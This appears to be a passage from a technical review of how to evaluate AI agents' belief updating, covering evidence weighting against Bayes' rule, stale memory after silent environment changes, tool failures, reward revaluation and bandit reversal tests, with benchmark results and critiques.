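These shifts measure weights only indirectly, because they also depend on how an agent chooses between claims. An agent that always picks the more probable claim will shift by 100 points even if it gives the records only a tiny weight. An agent that assigns the correct probability to each claim and picks claims at random with those probabilities will shift by 75 points, close to Grok's result. The evaluator would need the agents' probabilities to tell bad weighting from random choice.

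A model that shifts only slightly may still be able to use the records. Qwen3.5-27B shifted by only 1.0 point with the original prompt, but by 25.6 points when the researchers restated the relevant facts at the end. When they organized the facts by source and added a rule for weighing evidence, the model shifted by 64.4 points. Qwen3.5-9B never shifted by more than 0.6 points, even with the rule.

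The same benchmark tests whether models double-count evidence. When a second messenger passed on the same original observation, Qwen3.5-27B's choices changed by 5.7 points. Giving that messenger a separate observation changed them by a further 58.7 points, so the model distinguished repetition from independent support. But the results depended on the arrangement of the evidence. GPT-6 Sol's choices changed by 42.3 points in this comparison and by 0.7 in another test of independence, so a single score can't summarize how a model treats evidence with a shared origin.

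Presentation order should have no effect on an agent's choices if the prompt states when each event happened. Reversing the order changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 43.7 points, but GPT-6 Sol's by only 0.2. In a repeat of the test, adding irrelevant text reduced the effect in Qwen3.5-27B from 41.8 to 16.0 points, so the effect depended partly on the prompt's layout.

Cheng and colleagues studied the effect of evidence order with persuasion games based on trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A model playing the court received the evidence over three rounds and decided each time whether to convict. Either the evidence most favourable to the prosecution came first, or the order was reversed. GPT-5 was told to follow Bayes' rule. In the first round, it convicted in 87.0% of cases when that evidence came first and 21.9% when it came last.

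An ideal court would also reach different verdicts after seeing different evidence, so this gap isn't an order effect. An order effect can only show up in the verdicts after the final round, when the court has seen all the evidence. The researchers report that all six models convicted more often when the prosecution's evidence came first. They also count the sharp fall in convictions after strong early evidence as a violation of Bayes' rule, but an ideal court would also become less certain as weaker or contrary evidence arrived.

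### Stated beliefs and beliefs that guide action

A comparison with Bayes' rule depends on how the evaluator measures the agent's beliefs. The simplest method is to ask the agent for a percentage. If token probabilities are available, the evaluator can instead pose a multiple-choice question and read the probability of each answer letter. Models are often biased towards particular letters, so Samanta and colleagues repeated each question with every answer in every position and averaged the results.

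*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) asks a model for all the quantities in Bayes' rule: how likely an outcome is, how likely the evidence would be with and without that outcome, and how likely the outcome is given the evidence. It then checks whether the last answer follows from the others. The paper treats these answers as commitments the model makes to its user, without assuming that they match anything inside the model. That is reasonable for a model that gives advice, but an agent also acts, and its actions may not follow from the beliefs it states.

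Sobotka and colleagues calculated the best action given each model's internal beliefs about its opponent's strategy. Taking that action would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. Llama 3.1 70B's play achieved only 34.4% of the possible improvement over random choice, and the best response to its internal beliefs would have achieved 96.2% of the rest. Part of the problem was that the models preferred the letter A. They often chose the best action with a probability above 0.9 when it was labeled A, but much less reliably when it was labeled B.

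The result for internal beliefs needs some caution, because the researchers trained the probes on the opponents' true strategies, and a linear model that saw only the game history predicted these strategies almost as well. The probes may therefore have extracted a count of past actions that the language model never used as a belief. But the researchers found the same pattern in the beliefs the models stated, which can't be an artefact of the probes. In GPT-5.4 mini, the gap largely disappeared in games with two actions but returned in games with three.

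An evaluator can also infer the belief that guides an agent's actions by varying the rewards. Suppose a correct order from B earns 1 and a correct order from A earns *k*. An agent that maximizes expected reward switches from B to A when *k* exceeds its odds for B. The ideal purchasing agent switches at 19/4 = 4.75, and the double-counting agent at 19/16 = 1.19. If an agent states a belief of 0.826 but switches at 1.19, its actions don't reflect its stated belief. The method can't show whether the agent acts on a different belief or fails to compare the rewards correctly.

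### Objections to the standard

Outside controlled tests, nobody knows the true likelihoods, and asking the model for them doesn't always help. In one study in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), 99.0% of the likelihood ratios from GPT-4o and 95.6% of those from Claude were infinite. This happens when a model assigns the evidence zero probability under one hypothesis, and Bayes' rule then requires complete certainty, whatever the prior.

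An evaluator can often use a range of likelihoods instead of exact values. If inspectors are right between 90% and 98% of the time, the correct weight of their reports is between 2.20 and 3.89, so an agent that gives them a weight of 1.39 is underweighting them even if their accuracy is at the bottom of that range. Some tests don't require likelihoods. An exact copy of a document the agent has already counted should get a weight of 0, however reliable its source is, and reversing the order of the documents should never change the agent's final belief.

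Another objection is that real evidence is rarely independent. Bayes' rule still applies, but each document's likelihood ratio must take account of the documents before it:

LR₂ = P(d₂ | B, d₁) / P(d₂ | A, d₁)

Suppose a second ordinary report naming A has a 50% chance of being a copy of the first and is otherwise independent. If A is reliable, the second report agrees with the first with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. If B is reliable, the probability is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. The ratio in favour of A is 1.5, so the second report should get a weight of 0.41, compared with 1.39 for an independent report and 0 for a certain copy. The chance of copying is hard to estimate, and an evaluator who doesn't know it can again use a range.

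The agent and its source can also be prone to the same errors. According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, models adopt a source's mistakes more often when they already found the same wrong answer plausible. Tests that replace a tool's output with an arbitrary wrong value can miss this, because the agent had no tendency to believe that value.

People can also disagree about the prior. With two hypotheses, the evaluator can avoid this dispute by scoring the change in log-odds, which is the same for every prior. If the final belief matters, the evaluator can ask for the agent's belief before it sees the evidence and use that as the prior.

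This doesn't work as well when there are many hypotheses, as with a coin that could have any bias. A model whose prior favors nearly fair coins should update more slowly than the formula in BayesBench, so the smaller models' slow updating might be reasonable. The same prior couldn't justify the larger models' predicting heads with near certainty after about three quarters of the flips came up heads.

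## Testing the agent after the environment changes

A regime is a period in which the environment and the reward stay the same. When the regime changes, an agent's accurate records can become stale evidence.

### Why stale evidence still looks relevant

In *When Nothing Announces the Change*, Ren and Zhang (2026) describe a user who asks an agent to repay a friend for dinner and provides the friend's phone number. The agent looks up the number, pays the matching account and stores a note of it. Later the number passes to somebody else, and nobody tells the agent. When the user makes the same request again, the agent retrieves the note, skips the lookup and pays a stranger. The note matches the request and was accurate when the agent wrote it, so neither a similarity score nor a check for internal contradictions would reveal the problem.

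Tools and dynamics can also change without notice. A calendar service may stop working while its name and description stay the same, or a path that used to be safe may now end in a hole. Run and Ding also describe changes in what an action does. If two buttons swap functions, an agent that copies an old success can press the wrong button even when its plan is right.

Run and Ding recommend that evaluators report what changes, how the change unfolds over time and how visible it is to the agent. If the prompt announces the change, the test mainly shows whether the agent reads announcements. Otherwise, the agent has to infer the change from failures or look for it. A poorly chosen schedule can also make simple rules look good. An agent that uses only recent evidence does well if the old conditions never return, and one that keeps all its evidence does well if little changes. Run and Ding therefore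 recommend that memory tests include a case where the agent should discard old evidence and one where it should recover it.

### The supplier case after a change

Suppose both suppliers move production to new factories. Exactly one supplier is reliable, as before, but it could now be either, so all three old reports have a likelihood ratio of 1. The agent then receives one new ordinary report, which names A. The odds are 4 to 1 for A, so the agent's belief in A should be 0.80.

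An agent that still counts the old reports starts with odds of 19 to 4 for B. The new report reduces the odds to 19 to 16, so its belief in B is 0.543 and it orders from B. The agent that counted the copy as independent also had a belief of 0.543 before the move, so you can't tell from the final belief alone whether an agent used stale evidence or counted the same evidence twice.

If nobody announces the move, the agent can't be sure that the old reports are stale. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that they are, its belief in B before the new report should be halfway between 0.826 and 0.5, which is 0.663. After the report, it should be 0.330. The agent should order from A whenever it puts the chance of a change above 8%, so an evaluator can expect the order to switch even if the agent has only weak evidence of a move. The evaluator can expect a belief of exactly 0.80 in A only if the agent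 had a way to learn about the move.

### Paired contexts and the stale-context score

Run and Ding's stress test begins with a phase in which the old evidence is useful. The evaluator then changes the environment and gives the agent the same decision with four different contexts. The table shows what each agent's order is worth in the supplier case, with 1 for an order from the reliable supplier and 0 for any other:

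| Context | Discards old reports | Still counts old reports | Ignores all reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Current evidence only | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Current and stale evidence | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Full history, cut at the change | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The stale-context score is the performance lost when stale evidence joins the valid evidence:

stale-context score = J(valid context) − J(valid and stale context)

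Here *J* is the agent's expected reward. The score is 0.60 for the agent that still counts the old reports and 0 for the other two. A score of zero doesn't show that an agent handles stale evidence well, because the agent that ignores all reports also gets zero. The evaluator can identify that agent only by comparing its results with and without current evidence.

In this example, the second and fourth contexts contain the same report. They differ when some old evidence is still valid, such as a supplier's delivery terms, because cutting the history at the change also removes that evidence. The agent's performance with the cut history shows how well it could do if it knew exactly when the change happened. If the agent does well with the cut history but badly with the full one, it can act in the new regime but can't tell which evidence applies there.

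The contexts should otherwise match, as in other context ablations, so Run and Ding suggest replacing the stale records with neutral text or current records of the same length. They also recommend stale evidence that was strong in the environment it came from, since weak evidence is too easy to ignore. The stale evidence should also conflict with the current evidence. If the new report had named B, the old reports would have supported the same order and done no harm. Averaged over both possibilities, the score of the agent that counts old reports falls from 0.60 to 0.30.

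### Silent changes with a stable control

An agent may perform worse after a change because it relied on stale evidence, because the task became harder, or because its memory no longer helps. To separate these causes, Ren and Zhang built StaleWorld, a benchmark of 787 tasks in simulated apps for payments, messages, music and notes. The agent attempts each task six times and keeps its memory between attempts. After the third attempt, the researchers alter the database so that the correct answer or action changes, without mentioning it in the prompt. In a control arm, the same agent attempts the same task six times with no alteration.

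They then compare the change in success between the two arms, a method called difference-in-differences (DiD):

DiD = (after − before, with alteration) − (after − before, without alteration)

The table gives the results for Qwen3.8-27B on 700 of the tasks:

| Memory | Before, altered arm | After, altered arm | After, control arm | DiD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.2% | 68.9% | 72.4% | −2.8 points |
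| Retrieved notes | 78.4% | 18.4% | 83.4% | −64.8 points |
| Notes with live checks | 74.2% | 70.6% | 80.7% | −9.7 points |

After the alteration, the agent with retrieved notes scored 65.0 points lower than in the control arm. Comparing it with the agent without memory splits this drop into three parts. The agent lost the 11.0 points that notes added when nothing was altered (83.4 against 72.4). The altered tasks were also harder, by 3.5 points for the agent without memory. On those tasks, the agent with stale notes scored a further 50.5 points below the agent without memory, so most of the drop came from notes that misled the agent.

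On tasks that asked for an answer, the agent repeated its old answer in all 1,260 attempts where it had previously solved the task, while the agent with no memory never did. Poor retrieval can't explain this. When 56 tasks shared one memory and the researchers reworded each request, the system retrieved the right note with about 96% precision, but its success rate after the environment changed was only 25.6%, compared with 91.7% in the control arm.

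Success rates alone would not have revealed the most serious errors. On tasks that required only an action, the agent with retrieved notes succeeded 43.3% of the time after the environment changed, compared with 37.1% for the agent without memory. But it also acted on the wrong target in 143 of 849 attempts, for example by paying the wrong person, while the agent without memory did so once.

The agent may have been right to trust its notes, because it had seen no sign of a change and trusting them was the best policy in the control arm. Ren and Zhang compare the effort of a check with the expected loss from skipping it, which is the probability of a change multiplied by the loss from a stale result. Looking up a phone number takes little effort, and a payment to a stranger can be impossible to undo, so the agent should check before paying even if changes are rare.

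Their own memory system attaches such a check to each note. A note about a payment, for example, includes the phone number and the account it led to, and the software looks up the number again before the agent reuses the note. The checks rejected all 537 invalid notes in the first attempt after the change, but a system that threw away every note would have done just as well on this test. The researchers also made changes that should not matter, such as adding unrelated contacts, and the checks rejected none of the 3,271 notes that were still valid.

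Some checks save time by rereading only the top few items in a ranked list, so they can miss a song that jumps from far down the list to first place. In the main experiment, the researchers wrote the checks by hand. On 87 unfamiliar tasks where the model wrote its own checks, the agent succeeded 55.9% of the time after the environment changed, compared with 36.8% with ordinary retrieved notes and 55.2% with no memory. Checked memory took less work than starting again on these tasks but was hardly more accurate.

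### Recognizing a change and acting on it

In StaleWorld, the agent has to look outside its context to discover the change. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, put the evidence of the change in the context. Each of their 400 scenarios hides two remarks by a user in a long chat history, and the second remark makes the first out of date without saying so. In one, a user who cycles to work every day later mentions a broken leg. The researchers ask three kinds of question:

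- A direct question asks whether the old fact still holds, such as whether the user still cycles to work.
- A question with a false premise takes the old fact for granted, such as a request for a maintenance plan because the user rides every day.
- A practical question mentions neither fact but depends on the current one, such as a request for a commuting plan for the week.

In half the scenarios, both remarks concern the same fact, such as where the user lives. In the rest, as with the broken leg, a change in one fact undermines another. The table gives the share of acceptable responses, with the first kind of scenario before the slash and the second after it:

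| System | Direct | False premise | Practical | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% / 42% | 4% / 3.5% | 39% / 23% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
| GPT-4o mini with CUPMem | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% | 68.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model without added memory software, usually recognized that a fact had changed when asked directly, but often accepted the old fact when the user assumed it was still true. An evaluator who asked only direct questions would have overestimated how well it used the new evidence. These models predate May 2026, and later ones may do better, but the difference in performance between kinds of question is a reason to include all three.

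The main problem again came after retrieval. LightMem, a memory system running on GPT-4o mini, retrieved the new remark for 77.5% of the false-premise questions. When it did, 99.0% of its responses were still wrong. When a new remark arrived, LightMem often found the old one among related memories but marked only 3.3% of those old remarks for updating. Chao and colleagues built CUPMem to decide which old remarks need updating as each new one arrives. It looks for older facts that the new remark might undermine, including facts about other subjects, and labels each one current, stale or uncertain. Without CUPMem, GPT-4o mini scored 8.7%.

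All 1,200 questions in STALE concern a fact that the researchers consider out of date. A system that called every old memory stale could therefore score well, and STALE lacks the harmless changes that StaleWorld includes, which would expose such a system. Some of the changes are also less certain than the scoring implies. In one scenario, a user who settled in Portland later finds a desert scorpion in a boot. The scoring treats this as proof that the user has moved away, but the user could be travelling. An ideal agent would become less confident about where the user lives and perhaps ask.

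### When tools stop working

A failed tool gives the agent direct evidence of a change, but the agent still has to respond to it. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapts a psychological test in which people sort cards by a rule that changes without warning. The agent has three groups of five tools for scheduling meetings. All fifteen tools take the same inputs and do the same job, but only one group works at a time, and the others return a bare failure message.

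Each run lasts 90 turns, and the working group can change after turns 15, 40 and 65. At turn 40, Ye copies the saved session into three branches. In one, the first group starts working again, in another, a third group works for the first time, and in the control, nothing changes. The two changed branches split again at turn 65. Since all branches start from the same session, differences between them can't come from different histories.

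Accuracy is the product of the agent's shares of correct calls after each change:

accuracy = s₁ × s₂ × … × s_K

Each *s* is the share of calls to the interchangeable tools that went to the working group. Ye also measured how often the agent completed the task, which only required it to call the working group at some point and meet the task's other conditions. These are the results for the turn-40 branches, averaged over 16 runs, with accuracy first and completion second:

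| Model | No change | First group returns | Third group starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.28, 98% | 0.27, 100% | 0.14, 87% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.82, 94% | 0.41, 75% | 0.38, 66% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.64, 80% | 0.45, 74% | 0.15, 39% |
| MiMo V2.5 | 0.22, 100% | 0.31, 99% | 0.06, 60% |

GPT-5.5 had low accuracy but completed most tasks, because it kept calling the working group while calling other groups too. An agent that always calls one extra group has a share of one half, so its accuracy after two changes is 0.25 even if it never fails a task. GPT-5.5 was just as inaccurate in the control branch, where nothing had changed, so this habit isn't mainly a response to the change. DeepSeek's accuracy halved after either change. In some runs it settled on one group early and kept calling that group after it had failed.

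Ye then added an instruction to reuse whichever tool had just worked, switch groups immediately after a failure, and avoid mixing groups in the same turn. Averaged over all nine branches, GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek's from 0.38 to 0.74. MiMo's barely changed, from 0.13 to 0.15, and Gemini's rose only from 0.25 to 0.32.

GPT-5.5's gain probably overstates how much better it became at detecting changes. The instruction forbids the mixing that had kept its accuracy low. After a third group started working, GPT-5.5 missed the working group in only 18% of turns without the instruction and in none with it. For DeepSeek, this rate fell from 36% to zero, so a larger part of its gain came from leaving tools that had stopped working.

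More informative failure messages made little difference. With a message stating that a tool was temporarily unavailable, accuracy on one sequence of changes went from 0.06 to 0.05 for GPT-5.5 and from 0.34 to 0.36 for DeepSeek. Each model had only four or five runs with the new message, but the results don't suggest that the agents had failed to adapt because the original message was too vague.

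The instruction to switch after one failure works here because, in this test, a working tool never fails. Suppose instead that a working tool fails 10% of the time, a broken one always fails, and there is a 1 in 25 chance that the tool has broken since the last turn. After one failure, the probability that the tool has broken is 0.29, so the agent should usually try it again. After a second, independent failure, the probability rises to 0.81. An agent that follows the instruction would abandon a working tool too soon, yet it would still get full marks on Ye's test.

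### Recovery time

An average over the whole period after a change can't show whether an agent failed briefly or never adapted. Run and Ding define recovery time as the number of steps before the agent's performance comes close to that of an ideal policy for the new regime. If the change happens at step τ:

recovery time = smallest k for which mean J over w steps from τ + k ≥ α × mean J* over the same steps

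*J* is the agent's performance, and *J\** is the ideal policy's performance. The evaluator chooses the target fraction α, such as 0.9, and the window *w*, which prevents a single lucky step from counting as recovery. Some agents never reach the target, so an evaluator should also report how many reached it.

An agent can take longer to recover from a change when it has more stale evidence. In the supplier case, an agent that counts all its old reports needs two new ordinary reports naming A before it orders from A. If three independent inspectors had named B before the change, it would need seven, because the old log-odds of 8.83 are more than six times the 1.39 that each new report adds. An agent that discards the old evidence needs only one new report in either case. Run and Ding suggest testing for this by varying the length of the old history while keeping the new evidence the same. If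 recovery takes longer with a longer history, old evidence is outweighing new evidence.

StaleWorld shows that recovery can depend on how an agent manages its memory. With retrieved notes, success was 14.7% in the first attempt after the change and 20.3% in the next two. With live checks, it was 65.7% and then 73.1%, because the agent solved the task again and stored a new note. Deleting notes after a fixed number of attempts also helped, but it removed them whether or not they were still correct. In a longer test with changes at irregular times, success after a change was 12% with notes that never expired, 66–70% with notes that expired after two to four attempts, and 89% with a checked memory that also showed the agent what had changed.

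An agent can discover some changes only by acting, because it can't look them up. *GLOVE* (Yin and Du, 2026) treats each stored record as a hypothesis about what an action does in a given situation, and compares each new outcome with the stored ones. If enough outcomes in a row are rare or absent in the records, it repeats the action to estimate the action's current effect. It then deletes the contradicted records and stores the new outcomes.

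With GPT-4o and a simple retrieval memory, success on a web shopping task fell from 85% to 0% after the researchers changed the site, but stayed at 85% with GLOVE. On a grid game with hidden holes, success fell from 85% to 0% without GLOVE and was 75% with it. An agent with no memory succeeded only 5% of the time on either changed task, so these falls, though similar to StaleWorld's, show mostly that the memory had stopped helping. They give little evidence that stale records were worse than no records.

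Repeating an action can be dangerous or impossible outside a game. Yin and Du tested a version of GLOVE that hides the suspect records and waits for the same situation to recur. The agent still recovered from both changes in the grid game, but 6 and 9 episodes later than with immediate repetition.

Agents that run more tests after a change don't always adapt better. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai et al., 2026) let agents test a hidden rule whenever they liked, then changed part of the rule without warning. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect choice scores 100, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67.3, GPT-6 Sol 61.9 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 52.9. After the change, DeepSeek repeated an average of 16 old tests, compared with 10 for Gemini and 7 for GPT-6 Sol, but it was the least accurate of the three at identifying what had changed.

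The researchers also ran the same tasks with a rule that never changed, which raised scores by 6.2 points on average and DeepSeek's by 14.7. GPT-6 Sol's score barely changed, so it lost most of its points by failing to learn the rule initially. When the researchers left completed cases in the context, including cases from before the change, scores rose by 9.4 points on average. Qwen3.8-27B did worse, however, and also reduced its own testing the most. Partly outdated evidence can still help an agent, unless it leads the agent to stop testing.

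### When an old regime returns

Suppose the two suppliers move back to their original factories and the same supplier is reliable as before. The three old reports are valid again, the report from the new factories is stale, and the agent's belief in B should return to 0.826. An agent that deleted the old reports has to start again from even odds or, worse, orders from A because of the stale report.

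Run and Ding's test puts the agent in one regime, then a second, then the first again. It compares an agent that has lost its evidence from the first regime with one that still has it. Good recovery after the first change but poor performance when the old regime returns suggests that the agent forgets too much. The middle phase is essential because an agent that never adapted to the second regime will also do well when the first returns. Ye saw something like this when running the tool test in a second agent framework. DeepSeek made 81% of its calls to the working group in the first phase, 20% in each of the next two, and 89% when the first group started working again. The agent had mostly failed to adapt in the middle phases, so the 89% is not a sign that it used old evidence well.

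Claude Opus 4.8 is a clearer example of recovery. In six runs, it almost always included the third group once that group started working, though it sent only 34% of its calls there. When the first group returned, the model sent 97% of its calls to that group.

An agent can also fail to notice that earlier conditions have returned because it avoids the action that would reveal the change. In Yin and Du's grid game, the first change put a hole below one square, and the second made moving down safe again. An agent that kept only the latest outcome of each action succeeded in 16 of 20 episodes after the first change. It succeeded in none after the second, because its record of the hole kept it from moving down in any of its 381 moves. Preferring recent evidence couldn't help, since each record was already the most recent available.

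GLOVE succeeded in 15 of 20 episodes after the second change. Yin and Du attribute this to re-testing suspect records even when the agent would avoid the recorded action. An action that the agent never takes can't produce a surprising outcome, so something else has to trigger the test, such as the age of the record or other signs of change. Deleting all records at regular intervals also let the agent try moving down again, but it removed valid records too, and the agent succeeded in only 7 of 20 episodes.

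GLOVE deletes records it finds to be wrong, so it has to relearn earlier conditions by testing if they return. CUPMem keeps stale facts as history and stops the agent from treating them as current. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), agents that could keep, delete or condense their raw episodes while working through a series of puzzles kept them by default, and did better than agents that had to condense them. The puzzles didn't test a return to earlier conditions, but condensing could remove the details an agent would need to recognize one.

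## Testing the agent after the reward changes

The reward for an action can change while the rest of the environment stays the same. The purchasing agent's company may need less of what supplier B makes, or start judging orders by quality instead of speed. The old reports on the suppliers are then as accurate as before. An evaluator has to check that the agent changes the right thing and leaves the rest alone:

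| Case | What should stay fixed | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| Announced change in what is valued | Beliefs about how the world works | The action |
| Hidden reversal of which action pays | Beliefs about how the task works | The belief about which action pays, and so the action |
| Old records scored under a former rule | Beliefs about what happened | The reading of the old rewards |

### A change in payoff

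Suppose a correct order earns 10 from either supplier and a wrong one earns nothing. The ideal agent assigns a probability of 0.826 to B being the reliable supplier, so it expects to earn 8.26 by ordering from B and 1.74 by ordering from A. The company then announces that a correct order from B will earn only 2. The expected earnings from B fall to 1.65, so the agent should order from A, even though it still thinks B is probably the reliable supplier.

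The agent should not reweight any evidence when the reward changes. If it orders from A but also lowers its belief in B, it has made the right choice but mistaken the payoff for information about reliability. The evaluator can't detect this error from the order alone, so they should ask for the agent's belief before and after the announcement.

A payoff of 2 is also a weak test by itself, because the two orders differ in value by only 0.09. The table shows the best order at several payoffs, given the beliefs of three agents:

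| Payoff for a correct order from B | Weighs correctly (0.826) | Counts the copy as independent (0.543) | Reads only the inspector's report (0.950) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | B | B | B |
| 5 | B | A | B |
| 2 | A | A | B |
| 0.4 | A | A | A |

An agent that still orders from B at a payoff of 2 may have ignored the announcement, or it may have understood it but been too sure of B. At a payoff of 0.4, even the agent that reads only the inspector's report should switch, so an agent that still orders from B has probably failed to use the new payoff.

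### Revaluation tests in animals and people

Psychologists developed this kind of test to find out whether an animal acts because of the outcome it expects or just repeats what earned a reward in the past. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them a second food whether or not they pressed. They then gave one group an aversion to the food earned by pressing and a control group an aversion to the other food. When they tested the rats without delivering any food, the first group pressed less than the control group.

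No food arrived during the test, so the rats couldn't learn from it that pressing the lever now led to something unpleasant. They had to combine what they knew about the lever with their new dislike of the food. The control group had an aversion of similar strength, so an aversion to some food could not by itself explain the difference.

An animal that keeps performing the action isn't necessarily acting out of habit. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence for sugar water, then made them ill once. The rats cut back on the second action but not the first. In a further experiment, rats that had tasted the sugar water again after the illness also performed the first action less. The researchers conclude that an animal adjusts actions further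 from the reward only after it has experienced the reward's new value.

An evaluator should check that the agent has registered the new value before concluding that it can't adapt. It's also worth testing every step of a task, since a purchasing agent might stop ordering from supplier B but keep requesting its prices.

Later experiments separate a change in reward from a change in what leads to it. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a task in which people learn two sequences of three stimuli, with a different reward at the end of each sequence. They then see both sequences again from the second stimulus onwards, with one change. In reward revaluation, the two rewards are swapped. In transition revaluation, the third stimuli swap sequences, and each still leads to the same reward as before. Finally, people choose between the two starting stimuli, which they haven't seen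 since the change.

A learner that stores only a value for each starting point will fail both tests, while one that works through the sequence step by step can pass both. *Predictive representations* (2024) discusses a third kind of learner, which uses a successor representation to store the states that usually follow each starting point. It can adapt to new rewards but not to a new sequence. People adapt to both changes, but more fully to new rewards.

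An agent's notes can differ in the same way. Suppose order form 7 goes to a broker who buys from supplier B:

- "Form 7 is the best choice" doesn't help the agent adapt to either kind of change.
- "Form 7 buys from supplier B" lets the agent adapt if B's payoff falls, but misleads it if the broker switches to A.
- Separate notes on where the form goes and where the broker buys let the agent adapt to both.

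### Running a revaluation test on an agent

*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) proposes a version of this test for language-model agents but doesn't report running it. Two identical copies of an agent first learn by earning rewards for their responses, one briefly and the other for much longer. The experimenter then makes one outcome worthless, either by telling the agent or by setting the reward to zero in a separate phase without announcing it. The final test provides no feedback, for the same reason that Adams and Dickinson withheld food.

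Their design trains the agent, but an evaluator can adapt it to an agent with fixed weights by varying how many past successes are in the context. To test a silent change, the evaluator could add records of deliveries from B that earned nothing, without showing the orders that led to them. The agent then has to connect those deliveries to its own orders.

If the agent keeps ordering from B, it may not know which order leads to which outcome, or it may know and repeat the order anyway. Schulz and Scheuber discuss an experiment in which people with obsessive-compulsive disorder more often kept responding for worthless outcomes, but also knew less about which response earned which outcome. An evaluator can ask the agent what each order leads to. If it answers correctly but repeats the old order only when its history of successes is long, the repetition itself is probably influencing its choice.

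Schulz and Scheuber warn that a language model could reproduce this pattern from texts about habits. They would give more weight to evidence from an intervention inside the model, such as disabling the route from a cue to a response. Their warning matters more for claims that a model has habits like a person's than for an evaluator who only needs to know whether the agent will keep placing bad orders.

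### How quickly should an agent notice a reversal?

When nobody announces the change, the agent has to infer it from its rewards. Psychologists often study this with a two-armed bandit, a task where the subject repeatedly chooses between two options, called arms, that have different chances of giving a reward. For example, one arm might give a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities might swap after 50 trials.

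If an agent knows these odds and expects a 2% chance of a swap before each trial, three losses in a row after a long run of wins should make it about 68% confident that the arms have swapped. That is enough for it to try the other arm. Its first three choices after the swap will all lose about half the time.

An agent that assumes the arms never swap will take much longer to switch. In 50 trials on the better arm, it can expect 40 wins and 10 losses, or 30 more wins than losses. After the swap, losses outnumber wins by only 0.6 per trial, so it needs about 50 more trials to return to even odds on which arm is better. If the experiment ends at trial 100, the agent may never switch, even though it has counted every reward correctly under its assumption. Evaluators should therefore tell the agent that the rewards may change, unless they want to test whether it considers this on its own.

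Old rewards are still useful after a swap. An agent that knows the two arms' rewards have been swapped should count every earlier win on the first arm as evidence against choosing that arm now. Run and Ding distinguish reward switches from changes in the environment's dynamics partly because past feedback must be reinterpreted this way.

### Reversal and card sorting in language models

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, ran this 80/20 task on Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B further trained on human choices from 160 experiments. Over 32 runs, Centaur on average shifted only weakly to the newly better arm. In some runs it kept choosing the first arm to the end, and in others it moved between the arms almost at random. Llama 3.1 70B without the extra training reversed its choices more clearly.

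Centaur was still better than Llama at predicting the next choice in sequences produced by a simulated learner. Most of these choices repeat the previous one, so even a rule that always predicts repetition does well except around the switch. An evaluator who scores an agent one step at a time against logged histories could miss a failure that appears only when the agent's own choices determine what it sees next.

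In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested five models and 120 people on card sorting, the task on which Ye's test of failing tools is based. In each of 64 rounds, the player had to match an item to one of four cards by colour, shape or number, without being told which of these was the current rule, and learned only whether the match was correct. The rule changed after eight correct matches in a row. Players were told in the instructions that it could change, but not when.

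GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all outperformed the people, and DeepSeek-R1 matched them. However, those four models made more perseverative errors (following the old rule after a change) than other errors, while people and DeepSeek-R1 made fewer.

This doesn't mean that the four models were rigid, because even a perfect player will usually make one perseverative error after each change. Nothing reveals the change until a match fails. The player then has to try one of the two other rules and will be wrong half the time. So if each rule always points to a different card, a perfect player makes about twice as many perseverative errors as non-perseverative ones. People made proportionally more non-perseverative errors because they made more random mistakes. In the learning model that Li and colleagues fitted to the choices, the four models also responded more strongly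 than people to both correct and incorrect feedback.

The evaluator can measure rigidity better by counting perseverative errors beyond the first after each change. They also have to confirm that the agent had learned the old rule. Ye counts a return to the old choice as perseveration only if the agent had settled on that choice before the change.

*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) describes a reversal task in which people and models see invented words, respond left or right to each one, and learn whether they earned a reward. Two fixed sets of correct responses alternate without warning. The task can show whether an agent has learned both sets, because such an agent can use one surprising result to change its responses to words it hasn't seen since the switch. An agent that learns each word separately has to make a mistake on every word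 whose answer changed. The paper reports that people and models behaved similarly on this task.

### Rigid choices without a reversal

*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) tested DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 on bandits whose odds never changed. Each model played 200 runs of 100 trials per condition. When both arms gave a reward 25% of the time, the models usually settled on one of them. With the least random sampling settings, 90% to 97% of runs had the model choosing the same arm at least 80% of the time.

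This didn't reduce the expected reward, because any sequence of choices between identical arms earns 25 rewards on average. Rigidity also lost little reward when one arm gave a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%. Always choosing the better arm would earn 75 rewards on average, and the models earned between 72.7 and 74.2 at their best settings. They rarely checked the other arm, but checking had little benefit because the odds were fixed.

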